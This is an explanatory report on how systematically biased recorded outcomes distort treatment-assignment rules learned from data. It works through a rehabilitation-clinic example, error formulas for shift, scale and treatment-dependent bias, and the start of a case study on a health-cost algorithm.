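# How biased outcome measurements distort learned decision policies

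## Decision rules learned from recorded outcomes

A decision policy, or decision rule, is a function from what an organisation knows about a person to a decision about that person, such as whether to treat them. Hospitals use such rules to choose patients for surgery or extra care, and governments use them to choose applicants for job training. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have methods for learning these rules from data on how people fared with and without a treatment, which can be any intervention, such as a drug or a training course. The standard methods assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. This report is about how the learned rule is affected when those outcomes are systematically wrong for some people.

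The true outcome, Y*, is what the decision-maker wants to improve, measured without bias. The recorded outcome, Y, is the value in the data. Outcome measurement bias is a systematic difference between Y and Y* that depends on a person's group, whether they received the treatment, or both. Machine-learning researchers often call it label bias.

Suppose a clinic runs a rehabilitation programme for injured patients. Some months after the injury, an assessor examines every patient, whether or not they took part, and scores their recovery. The assessor scores patients from one group too low, so they get lower scores than other patients who have recovered equally well. Recovery is Y* and the score is Y. The clinic has only the scores and wants to use them to work out which future patients should get a place.

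### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y*(1), their recovery with the programme, and Y*(0), their recovery without it. The difference between them is what the programme does for that patient. Nobody ever sees this difference, because, as Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, stress, the data hold only the outcome under the decision each person actually got. Researchers can estimate an average instead, taken over people with the same known characteristics x (age, type of injury and so on). This average is the treatment effect:

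τ*(x) = E[Y*(1) − Y*(0) | X = x]

E stands for the average, and the bar means "among people with". Researchers often call this quantity the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. The formula gives the true effect, τ*(x), when computed from Y*, and the recorded effect, τ(x), when computed from recorded outcomes.

A policy π assigns each x either 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat). Its value is the average outcome in the population if everyone gets the decision that π assigns. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, measure value from the baseline of treating nobody, which gives a compact formula:

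V*(π) = E[π(X) τ*(X)]

Each person the policy treats contributes their treatment effect, τ*, to its value, and everyone else contributes zero. A policy that treats 40% of patients and raises recovery among them by an average of 5 points has a value of 2 points per person in the population. If treatment costs c per person, in the same units as the outcome, τ* − c replaces τ*.

### Learning a rule from a trial or from past records

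The National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, a randomised trial of an American training programme, is a standard test case for learned decision rules. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, used its data on 11,204 adults. A lottery had made two thirds of them eligible for training, job-search help and other services over 18 months, and the outcome was each person's earnings in the 30 months after the lottery. They wanted to decide who should be eligible using only years of schooling and earnings in the year before the lottery.

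The simplest method sorts people into cells by those characteristics. Within each cell, the researcher subtracts the average earnings of the ineligible from the average earnings of the eligible, and the rule is to treat every cell where the difference is positive. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) reviews the theory of such rules, which starts with Charles Manski's 2004 work. Small cells give noisy averages, so a common alternative is to fit one regression of earnings on characteristics for the eligible and another for the ineligible, and to subtract the second prediction from the first.

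Another method, which Kitagawa and Tetenov call empirical welfare maximisation, scores whole policies without first estimating effects. With the JTPA lottery, the researcher multiplies the earnings of each person the lottery made eligible by 3/2 and those of each person it made ineligible by 3, to undo the unequal odds. A candidate policy's score is the sum of the weighted earnings of the people whose lottery result matches the policy's decision, divided by the sample size. The researcher then picks the highest-scoring policy from a permitted class, such as all policies that set one cut-off for schooling and one for prior earnings. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's data, the best-scoring linear rule favoured people with lower prior earnings, while the regression-based rule favoured people with higher ones.

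Decisions in past records were not randomized, so the analyst has to make two further assumptions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got treated must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (unconfoundedness), and each kind of person must have had some chance of either decision (overlap). Athey and Wager then score each person by adding a correction to a predicted effect. The correction depends on how far the person's actual outcome was from its prediction and how likely they were to get the treatment they got. The average score is right if either the outcome model or the model of who gets treated is right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust".

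Unconfoundedness, overlap and the lottery all concern who received the treatment, not whether the outcome was measured accurately. The methods use the outcome Y as recorded. Athey and Wager interpret Y as the utility that results from the decision, which is reasonable for their purposes. But if Y is a biased score, each of these methods will optimise the policy for that score rather than for utility.

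### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule, the *sign rule*, treats a person whenever the effect for people like them is positive. It suits a treatment that costs nothing and has no limit on places. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Liu and Ghassami, 2026) points out that the decision depends only on whether the effect is above or below zero. An estimate with the right sign therefore gives the right decision, even if its size is far off.

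A *cost rule* assigns treatment when the effect exceeds a cost c, so the decision depends on the size of the effect as well as its sign. The JTPA programme cost an average of $774 per person assigned to it. Chen, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, estimated that a rule ignoring this cost would treat 89% of applicants and gain $1,519 per member of the population. With the cost subtracted, the rule would treat 80% and gain $858. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the 80% figure runs from 53% to above 100%.

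Where places are limited, a *budget rule* ranks people by effect and works down the list until the places run out or the effects stop being positive. If the places run out first, the effect of the last person admitted becomes the threshold for treatment, as a fixed cost per person would be. The order of the effects then decides who gets in, and adding the same amount to everyone's effect would not change that order. A money budget is harder to apply because costs can differ from person to person and may have to be estimated, which is the case *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (2021) deals with. The rule also depends on which costs count towards the budget. *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022) limits the expected cost beyond that of treating nobody, so later savings can offset part of a treatment's cost if they return to the same budget.

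Many organisations decide whom to treat without estimating treatment effects. A *level rule* ranks people by a predicted level of need, risk or merit, usually the outcome they would have without treatment, and selects from the top. Sharma and Wilder list humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early-warning systems in schools among its uses. Level rules are practical because organisations can predict risk from old administrative records without running an experiment.

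Sharma and Wilder used five randomised trials to test whether the people at highest risk also benefit most. The trials covered grants to very poor households in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most of them, high-risk people did benefit more on average, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Ranking by effect did substantially better than ranking by risk when the model was given part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate accurate effect estimates. In most of the trials, however, the recorded characteristics were not enough to produce estimates that accurate. Level rules are therefore defensible, at least until organisations collect better data. Unlike the other three, they do not subtract untreated outcomes from treated ones, so each group's full recorded level enters the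 ranking.

### The observed and the unbiased optimal rule

The *observed optimal rule* maximises the average recorded outcome, net of cost and within any budget. The *unbiased optimal rule* does the same for the average true outcome. With a cost c and no budget limit, the observed rule treats where τ(x) > c and the unbiased rule treats where τ*(x) > c. Both use the same characteristics x, so neither has more information. For a level rule, the level replaces the effect, so the observed rule ranks by recorded need and the unbiased rule by true need.

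Liu and Ghassami compare a similar pair of rules when the outcome is measured correctly but a patient characteristic is mismeasured, for example when a physician's triage category stands in for the real severity of a disease. Their "naive" rule treats the category as the true severity, and they show that it can never have a higher value than the optimal rule based on the same measurements. Similarly, the observed rule can never have a higher value than the unbiased optimal rule, because the unbiased rule maximises the true outcome.

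*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) compares a patient's true and recorded potential outcomes in an example from heart care. A special care programme prevents the patient's heart attack but appears to cause one when judged by the recorded outcomes. Without the programme, the patient would have a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. With it, the patient would have no heart attack, but a doctor would wrongly diagnose one.

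Across a population, two numbers describe the gap between the rules. The first is the share of people treated differently, meaning the proportion for whom the two rules give different decisions. The second is the value lost, the true outcome given up by using the observed rule:

value lost = V*(unbiased optimal rule) − V*(observed optimal rule)

Both terms use the true outcome, net of any cost. When there is no budget limit, each wrong decision adds |τ*(x) − c| to the loss. This is the net benefit missed by someone wrongly left out, or the excess of cost over benefit for someone wrongly treated. When the number of places is fixed, each person wrongly left out is replaced by someone wrongly treated. If bias pushes 5% of the population out of a programme and lets another 5% in, the decision changes for 10% of the population. If the people pushed out would have gained 12 points each and their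 replacements gain 4, the loss is 5% of 8, or 0.4 points per member of the population.

The share of people whose decision changes and the average welfare loss can move separately, so either number alone would mislead. A bias that flips the decision for 30% of people, all within about $20 of the threshold, costs at most $6 per head. One that flips the decision for 2% of people, at a loss of $1,000 each, costs $20 per head. Chen and colleagues treat this difference as a statistical problem. People whose effect is exactly zero add nothing to the welfare gain but count fully in the share treated, which makes the share harder to estimate. In another analysis of the JTPA trial, *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) reports that 23% of individuals would get a different decision from the one under the optimal policy, although the estimated welfare gap was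 negative.

Value lost is close to what this literature calls regret, the welfare a learned rule gives up against the best available one. Regret usually comes from a limited sample, however, whereas the observed and the unbiased optimal rules are both defined for unlimited data. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the worst-case regret of their method shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the bound. A rule learned from biased records loses welfare to both the finite sample and the bias, and the theorem covers only the loss from the finite sample.

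### Three problems that resemble measurement bias

Groups can differ in their real outcomes. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training programme in which members of one group were almost 20% less likely than members of another to get an internship. It notes that caring duties, transport and unstable finances can hold people back even when a programme admits everyone equally. If the records of who got an internship are correct, Y equals Y* and the observed and unbiased rules are the same, even if the groups' results are very unequal. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) makes the general point that an algorithm can reproduce real inequalities accurately. In the rehabilitation clinic, one group's low average scores could come from a harsh assessor, poorer recovery, or both.

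Confounding is a fault in the comparison between treated and untreated people. If the clinic gives its places to the worst injured, participants may end up with lower scores than non-participants even though the programme helps and the assessor scores everyone accurately. Sharma and Wilder deliberately introduced confounding into their trial data by deleting the treated people with the largest estimated benefits and the untreated people with the smallest. This biased the effect estimates even though they left the remaining outcomes unchanged. Randomisation removes confounding, but an assessor can still score one group too low in a properly randomised trial.

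Outcomes may also be missing for people who were not selected. A clinic that records outcomes only for its participants has no data on how anyone fares without the programme, and a model fitted to past participants may not suit the people the clinic turned away. These problems can arise even when the recorded outcomes are accurate, because they cover only the people who were selected.

Several of these faults can occur together, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. Guerdan and colleagues simulated 60,000 people, with records that missed 40% of the adverse outcomes among the untreated, and tried to predict each person's true outcome without treatment. A model that separated treated from untreated people but learned from the faulty records was right 51% of the time. A model that learned from true outcomes but mixed the two groups was right 62% of the time. A model that learned from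 everyone's true outcome without treatment was right 77% of the time.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) distinguishes two senses of biased data. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. Data show societal bias when they accurately record objectionable social structures. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) explains the distinction using three worlds: the world according to data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. Statistical bias is a gap between the first two, and societal bias is a gap between the last two.

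"Unbiased" can mean that the measurement is accurate, or that the outcome is the one people would have had without discrimination. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) use the second meaning in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*. They look for the best policy in a "fair world", a version of the data as close as possible to the original in which, for example, race does not affect the outcome through pathways judged impermissible. They leave that judgement to policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and the public. Measuring an outcome accurately does not require that judgement, though someone still has to decide which outcome matters.

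Discrimination can cause statistical bias too. The standard example, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* also uses, is arrests as a measure of crime, where racist policing makes the measurement error differ by race. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) usefully reserves "bias" for the descriptive fact and "fairness" for the moral judgement about it. Unless stated otherwise, "unbiased" below has this descriptive sense. Y* is the accurately measured outcome, including the effects of any injustice that helped produce it.

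## When a biased outcome changes the best rule and when the bias cancels

Suppose the clinic's patients come from two groups. Measured accurately, the average recovery score in group A is 50 without the programme and 60 with it. In group B, it is 50 without the programme and 62 with it. The programme costs the equivalent of 8 points per patient. The true effects, 10 and 12 points, both exceed this cost, so the best rule is to treat everyone, for a net gain of 2 points per patient in group A and 4 in group B. If there aren't enough places for everyone, group B has priority.

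The assessor scores A accurately and B too low. This may change the best rule, depending on whether the error is the same for treated and untreated patients and on how the clinic uses the scores.

### The error in the effect

Let m₁(x) be the average error in the recorded outcomes of people with characteristics x if they get the treatment, and m₀(x) the average error if they do not:

m₁(x) = E[Y(1) − Y*(1) | X = x]

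m₀(x) = E[Y(0) − Y*(0) | X = x]

The average recorded outcome with treatment is the average true outcome plus m₁, and without treatment it is the average true outcome plus m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

τ(x) = τ*(x) + m₁(x) − m₀(x)

The recorded effect is therefore wrong only by the difference between the two average errors. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart, 2019) derives this result for the average effect in trials where participants report their own behaviour, such as how much salt they eat. The same subtraction works separately for each kind of person, and a decision rule depends on the effect for each kind.

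Purely random errors average zero in both arms, so they don't change τ, but they make it harder to estimate. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, using a trial in which iron supplements during pregnancy raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. They added enough random error to increase the spread of the measurements by 75%. The average estimate stayed at about 6.9, but the chance of missing the effect in a trial with 54 women per arm rose from roughly 20% to 38%. A clinic with noisy scores would still find the right rule with unlimited data, but it needs more patients to learn it.

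### A level shift drops out of the effect

Suppose the assessor scores every patient in B 10 points too low, treated or not. Then m₁ and m₀ are both −10, so their difference is zero. B's recorded average is 40 without treatment and 52 with it, a gain of 12, which is the true effect. The sign rule, the cost rule and the budget rule therefore all give the same decisions as they would with accurate scores.

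The bias does not cancel in level rules because they use the untreated score itself. If the clinic gives places to the patients with the lowest predicted scores, a B patient whose true score would be 54 gets a prediction of 44 and goes ahead of an A patient at 45, who is worse off. If the organisation instead selects for high scores, as a university does with applicants, the same shift moves B down the list. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, warn that hiring and admissions models trained on past human evaluations may inherit any unjust preference in those evaluations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested prediction models trained on data with increasing label bias. Unfairness between groups grew with the bias in every experiment, and label bias did considerably more damage than having too little data on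 the disadvantaged group.

For effect-based rules, the bias cancels only if the treated and untreated patients being compared have the same mix of groups. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) models historical data in which group membership influences both treatment and the recorded outcome. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the clinic used to treat 80% of A but only 20% of B. If an analyst pools the groups, the treated patients are mostly from A and the untreated patients mostly from B. With accurate scores, the pooled difference between treated and untreated patients would be 10.4 points. If B is scored 10 points too low, the difference rises to 16.4, because most B patients are untreated. Comparing patients within each group removes the extra 6 points, as would assigning treatment by a lottery with the same odds for both groups.

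The bias can also stop cancelling if the scores are cut off at zero or reduced to pass and fail. On a scale that stops at zero, a B patient with true scores of 5 untreated and 17 treated would get 0 and 7. The recorded gain is then 7 instead of 12, which no longer covers the cost. A pass mark can be worse, because it can hide the whole benefit. If the clinic records only whether a patient reaches 55, the typical B patient really goes from fail to pass, but the assessor's scores of 40 and 52 both count as fails. The typical A patient still counts as a success. An organisation can avoid the pass-mark problem by keeping the full scores.

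### Scale bias multiplies the effect

Now let the assessor multiply B's true scores by 0.6. The averages become 30 and 37.2. In general, if Y = sY* for some positive factor s,

τ(x) = E[sY*(1) − sY*(0) | X = x] = s τ*(x)

B's recorded effect is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. The assessor takes 20 points off the untreated average and 24.8 off the treated one, so the recorded effect is 4.8 points smaller than the true effect.

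The sign rule still treats B, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss. A cost rule excludes B because 7.2 is less than 8, so each member of B misses a net gain of 4 points. Under a budget, A gets the places because its 10 ranks above B's 7.2. Each place given to A instead of B loses 2 points of recovery.

In this example, it takes less bias to change the budget rule than the cost rule. B loses its priority once the factor falls below 10/12, or about 0.83, but it clears the cost until the factor falls below 8/12, or about 0.67. With a factor of 0.8, B's recorded effect is 9.6, so a clinic with enough places would still treat B, but one with too few would give them to the wrong group. If A's true effect were below 8, the cost rule would change first.

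Stretching causes the opposite mistake. A group whose true effect is 6 should not get a programme that costs 8. But if the group's scores are inflated by half, the recorded effect is 9, so the clinic treats the group at a net loss of 2 points per member.

If the assessor multiplies everyone's scores by 0.6, the recorded effects are 6 for A and 7.2 for B. Their order is still right, so a budget rule works, but under a cost rule the clinic refuses both groups because both recorded effects are below the threshold of 8. In *Causal Scoring*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022) call a score correct for "effect ordering" if a larger score always goes with a larger true effect. It is correct for "effect classification" if some cut-off on the score separates the people above the true threshold from the people below it. They prove that correct ordering guarantees correct classification at any threshold,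 but someone still has to find the matching cut-off. This is easy with a fixed number of places, because the clinic goes down the list until it has filled them. With a fixed cost, the clinic would have to know that a true effect of 8 points is recorded as 4.8.

Scale bias is easy to overlook because of how epidemiologists classify errors. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, call an outcome error non-differential if the recorded outcome is unrelated to the treatment among people with the same true outcome and characteristics. Multiplying all of B's scores by 0.6 meets that definition. Ackerman and colleagues remark that outcome error biases the average effect only when it is differential, which is true of errors unrelated to the true score but not of errors that grow with it.

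Non-differential errors often shrink effects, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that this has emboldened some researchers to treat their findings as lower bounds on the true effects. An underestimate is the cautious mistake when deciding whether a treatment works at all. But neither direction of error is cautious when deciding who gets the treatment, because underestimating the effect for B takes places away from B.

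Whether a bias cancels also depends on whether the rule compares gains in points or in percentages. B's measured rise from 30 to 37.2 is 24%, the same as the true rise from 50 to 62, so scale bias would not affect a rule based on percentage gains. The level shift would distort that rule, because it turns the true rise into one from 40 to 52, which is 30%. A clinic that values points of recovery still has to compare points, even if its bias would cancel in percentages.

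### Treatment-dependent bias can reverse the effect

Suppose the assessor scores B's untreated patients accurately but scores its treated patients 14 points too low, perhaps by holding people who took part to a higher standard. Then m₀ is 0 and m₁ is −14. In the records, B's average is 50 without treatment and 48 with it, so the recorded effect is 12 − 14 = −2.

The programme helps B more than A, but now appears to harm B. Even if the programme were free, the sign rule would exclude B, and each member of B would lose 12 points. With the cost of 8, the net loss is 4 points per member, the same as under the scale bias. A budget rule gives B no places. When free places are scarce, this loses 2 points for each place that goes to A instead, but any places left over after A is served stay empty, and each of those loses 12 points. Much smaller errors would change some decisions. B loses its priority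 when the assessor takes more than 2 points off the scores of its treated patients, and its measured benefit no longer covers the cost when the assessor takes off more than 4.

A level rule that uses predicted untreated scores is safe here, provided that the model learned only from untreated patients. Those scores are accurate.

Errors in measured outcomes are likely to depend on treatment, because patients and assessors often know who received it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) describes two ways this can inflate reported benefits. Treated patients may believe they have improved because they expected to, and they may understate their disappointment to be polite to the investigators. *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies* found that errors in reported salt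 intake can differ between treatment conditions and change over time.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of whether trials give different results when people know who received the treatment. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes. Across three studies covering 83 of these trials, the ratio of the unblinded to the blinded odds ratio was 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92). A value below 1 means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit. For scores on a continuous scale, one study found an exaggeration of 0.2 standard deviations. Comparisons between different trials were less clear, and the one that adjusted for other differences in trial design found no exaggeration (1.04, interval 0.88 to 1.22). The within-trial figures deserve more weight because they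 compare assessors in the same trial. They suggest a modest bias, usually in the treatment's favour, but do not show whether it differs between groups of patients.

Exaggerating the treatment effect equally for everyone doesn't change how groups rank by benefit, but it can lead a clinic to treat patients whose benefit is less than the cost of treatment. Suppose unblinded assessors added 3 points to every treated patient's score. A group with a true effect of 6 points would appear to gain 9, and the clinic would treat it at a loss if the cost were equivalent to between 6 and 9 points.

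A bias can sometimes help. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) shows that when effect estimates are very noisy, a bias that grows with the true effect can move the estimates further apart and so reduce ranking errors. If assessors overrated only B's treated patients by 3 points, the recorded gap between the groups would grow from 2 points to 5, and a small trial would be more likely to rank B first. Counting on this would be unwise, because the assessor in the running example lowers the estimate for the group with the larger effect, and nobody can tell helpful bias from harmful bias without some idea of the true effects.

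Real measurement errors can mix all of these types. Suppose the average recorded outcome is d₀ + s₀Y* for untreated people and d₁ + s₁Y* for treated people, where d is a shift and s a scale factor. Subtracting gives the general formula that Nab and colleagues derive:

τ(x) = (d₁ − d₀) + (s₁ − s₀) E[Y*(0) | X = x] + s₁ τ*(x)

The middle term matters most when the untreated average is large compared with the effect. Nab and colleagues simulated a test that reads 5% too high. Using it in both arms raised the estimated effect of the iron supplement only from 6.9 to 7.2, but the estimate rose to 13.3 when they used it only for the women who took the supplement. This is because untreated haemoglobin averages about 120 grams per litre, and 5% of that is 6, nearly as much as the whole effect. Even if the supplement did nothing, the records would show a benefit of about 6. In their simulations, the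 chance of detecting an effect that wasn't there rose from 5% to 48%.

When the scale factor is the same in both arms, VanderWeele and Li's correction recovers the true effect by subtracting the extra shift among the treated from the recorded effect, then dividing by the scale factor. For B's treated patients this gives (−2 + 14)/1 = 12. The correction requires knowing the shift and the scale factor, neither of which is in the clinic's own scores.

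VanderWeele and Li also compare this kind of error with unmeasured confounding. Suppose a study finds that a treatment multiplies the risk of an outcome by 1.1. To explain the whole finding, an unmeasured confounder would need risk-ratio associations of about 1.43 with both the treatment and the outcome. Measurement error could explain it if the treatment multiplied the chance of a positive record by only 1.1 among people with the same true outcome. VanderWeele and Li add that large errors of this kind may be uncommon for objective measurements such as death or height. That reassurance does not cover an assessor's opinion of someone's recovery, which is subjective.

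### Yes/no outcomes

Many records hold only a yes or a no, such as whether a patient returned to work. An error then takes one of two forms. The false positive rate a is the share of true failures that the records count as successes, and the false negative rate b is the share of true successes that they miss. Let p* be the true success rate and p the recorded one. The recorded successes are the true successes that the records catch plus the failures they get wrong:

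p = (1 − b) p* + a (1 − p*) = a + (1 − a − b) p*

If a and b are the same in both arms, the a at the front cancels when we subtract:

τ(x) = (1 − a − b) τ*(x)

So equal error rates act as a scale bias. Unlike a level shift in a score, they never cancel completely when the treatment has an effect, because the recorded success rate can then move by the same amount in both arms only if the error rates differ between them. The estimated treatment effect keeps the correct sign as long as a and b add up to less than 1, which is true of any record better than a coin toss. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* reports the expected underestimation of the effect in two case studies where analysts sorted patients into "responders" and "non-responders".

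Suppose the programme raises B's true success rate from 0.40 to 0.60, and the assessor misses 30% of B's successes in both arms. The recorded rates are 0.28 and 0.42, a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.20. A's gain is accurately recorded as 0.16. As a result, a budget rule based on the recorded gains puts A first, which loses 4 successes for every 100 places moved from B to A.

A report that gives only ratios would hide this. B's recorded success rate is 1.5 times as high with the programme as without it, which matches the true ratio, because missing the same share of successes in both arms leaves the ratio unchanged. The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show much the same for the odds ratio, which behaves much like a ratio of rates when cases are rare. With no false positives and equally many missed cases among vaccinated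 and unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was only 1% to 3% too high. With a false positive rate of 1%, it was between 8% and 38% too high. A policy's value depends on how many extra successes it brings, so an unchanged ratio does not rule out harm from missed successes.

When the error rates differ by arm, a₁ and b₁ apply to treated people and a₀ and b₀ to untreated people. With p₁* and p₀* for the true success rates in the two arms, the recorded effect is

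τ(x) = a₁ + (1 − a₁ − b₁) p₁* − a₀ − (1 − a₀ − b₀) p₀*

If the assessor misses 30% of successes only among B's treated patients, the recorded gain is 0.42 − 0.40, or 0.02. If the assessor misses 40% of them, the recorded gain is −0.04 and the programme appears harmful. Missing 30% only among the untreated inflates the gain to 0.32. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) allows for error rates that differ by treatment in its trial analysis by letting the treatment affect the error-prone record directly, as well as through the true outcome.

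Guerdan and colleagues found large differences of this kind in data from a care programme that used medical cost as a proxy for medical need. Among enrolled patients, the records wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those without it and missed 13% of those with it. Among patients not enrolled, the figures were 37% and 39%. Guerdan and colleagues think closer supervision may explain the gap, since enrolled patients get more care, which raises their costs. Enrolment was not random, so some of the gap could also reflect differences between the two groups of patients.

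If enrolment itself caused these error rates, the records could never show the programme working. If the programme cut the share of people in high need from 40% to 30%, the formula gives a recorded rise from 47% to 71%. Even if it cut the share from 100% to 0%, the recorded share would rise from 61% to 64%.

For level rules that use a cut-off, the balance between the two error rates can matter more than their total. A rule might flag anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If a and b are both 0.2, a true risk of 50% is recorded as 50%, so everyone stays on the correct side of the cut-off. If a is 0 and b is 0.4, a true risk of 50% is recorded as 30%, and the rule flags only people whose true risk exceeds 83%. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the same model was right 51% of the time when the records missed 40% of adverse outcomes, and 75% of the time when the errors were 20% in each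 direction.

### How much value the bias can cost

The value lost has an exact formula. Write π* for the unbiased optimal rule and π for the observed one. With a cost c and no budget limit, the definition of value gives

value lost = E[(π*(X) − π(X)) (τ*(X) − c)]

Where the rules agree, the first bracket is zero. Where only the unbiased rule treats, the first bracket is 1 and the true effect exceeds the cost, so the product is τ* − c. Where only the observed rule treats, the first bracket is −1 and the true effect is at most c, so the product is c − τ*. Both are equal to |τ* − c|. Hence

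value lost = E[ |τ*(X) − c| × 1{the rules disagree} ]

The last factor is 1 for people on whom the rules disagree and 0 for everyone else. The value lost per person in the population is therefore the share of people who get a different decision, multiplied by the average gap between true effect and cost among them. If B makes up 30% of the clinic's patients and the scale bias causes the clinic to refuse them all, the loss is 0.30 × 4, or 1.2 points per patient.

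Each person's loss also has an upper limit. If the rules disagree about someone, the true effect lies on one side of the cost and the recorded effect on the other side or exactly at it. The distance from the true effect to the cost then cannot be longer than the distance from the true effect to the recorded one, so

value lost ≤ E[ |τ(X) − τ*(X)| × 1{the rules disagree} ]

The right-hand side is the average error in the effect across everyone, again counting people whose decision doesn't change as zero. That error equals m₁ − m₀, so a level shift of any size adds nothing to it. Under the scale bias, B's effect is wrong by 4.8 and each member loses 4. Under the treatment-dependent bias, the effect is wrong by 14, and the loss is 4 with the cost or 12 without it.

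The bound holds for budget rules too, though the proof has to change because the threshold now depends on who else is applying. Leave out the cost for simplicity and split the value lost into two parts:

value lost = E[(π* − π)(τ* − τ)] + E[(π* − π) τ]

The second part compares the two rules using the recorded effects. It cannot be positive, because the observed rule is by definition the rule within the budget that does best on the recorded effects. The first part is zero where the rules agree and at most |τ* − τ| where they disagree, which gives the same bound. In the budget version of the scale bias, B's effect is wrong by 4.8 and A's is right, so moving a place from B to A can lose at most 4.8 points, and the actual loss is 2 points.

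Other researchers use the same algebra for errors from limited data. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) applies it to a clinician who chooses between two treatments based on a patient's predicted risk. A prediction error leads to a wrong choice only when the predicted and true risks fall on opposite sides of the clinician's threshold, and the loss is then the distance from the true risk to that threshold. *Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable* (2020) bounds the excess loss of a learned rule by the average error in an estimated quantity whose sign determines the decision. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (2023) adapts earlier results on classification to bound the welfare loss and the chance that the learned rule differs from the best one.

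A large error can also be harmless if it leaves the effect on the correct side of the threshold, as *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) illustrates. If the assessor gave B's treated patients 30 points too many, the recorded effect would be 42, and the clinic would still be right to treat B's patients.

The value lost to measurement error depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Suppose no one's recorded effect is wrong by more than 3 points. Then a cost rule can make mistakes only about people whose true effect is within 3 points of the cost, and none of them can lose more than 3 points. If they are 10% of the population, the average loss across the population is at most 0.3 points per person. An organisation that can put a limit on its measurement error could use this calculation to decide whether the error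 is worth investigating, but it sees only recorded effects, so it has to estimate how many true effects are near the threshold.

The table below shows which decisions each bias can change. It assumes that the analyst compares treated and untreated people within each group and that scale factors are positive. For yes/no outcomes, it also assumes that a and b sum to less than 1 in each arm. The level rule ranks people by their predicted outcome without treatment, using a model learned from untreated people. Rules that cannot use group membership raise further problems, which are discussed later, along with earnings records that show several of these patterns at once.

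| Bias in the recorded outcome | Sign rule | Cost rule | Budget rule | Level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift in one group | No change | No change | No change | Can change |
| Scale bias in one group | No change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Same scale factor for everyone | No change | Can change | No change | No change |
| Treatment-dependent bias in one group, untreated outcomes accurate | Can change | Can change | Can change | No change |
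| Same shift for all treated people, untreated outcomes accurate | Can change | Can change | No change while all recorded effects stay positive | No change |
| Yes/no errors in one group, same rates in both arms | No change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Yes/no errors in one group, different rates by arm | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change if untreated records contain errors |

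## Health: allocating extra care by recorded cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to score patients and consider the highest scorers first. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used scoring algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Here Y* is need and Y is cost.

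The industry assumes the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so it selects them by a level rule. The trials that Sharma and Wilder analysed suggest that this assumption is often right on average, though not for every patient. By industry estimates, organisations apply such risk-prediction tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### The algorithm and the data

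The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

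Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was trained on, as well as the patients' later medical records. They could therefore compare each patient's score with that patient's costs and health in the year the algorithm was predicting. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure.

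### Equal scores, unequal illness

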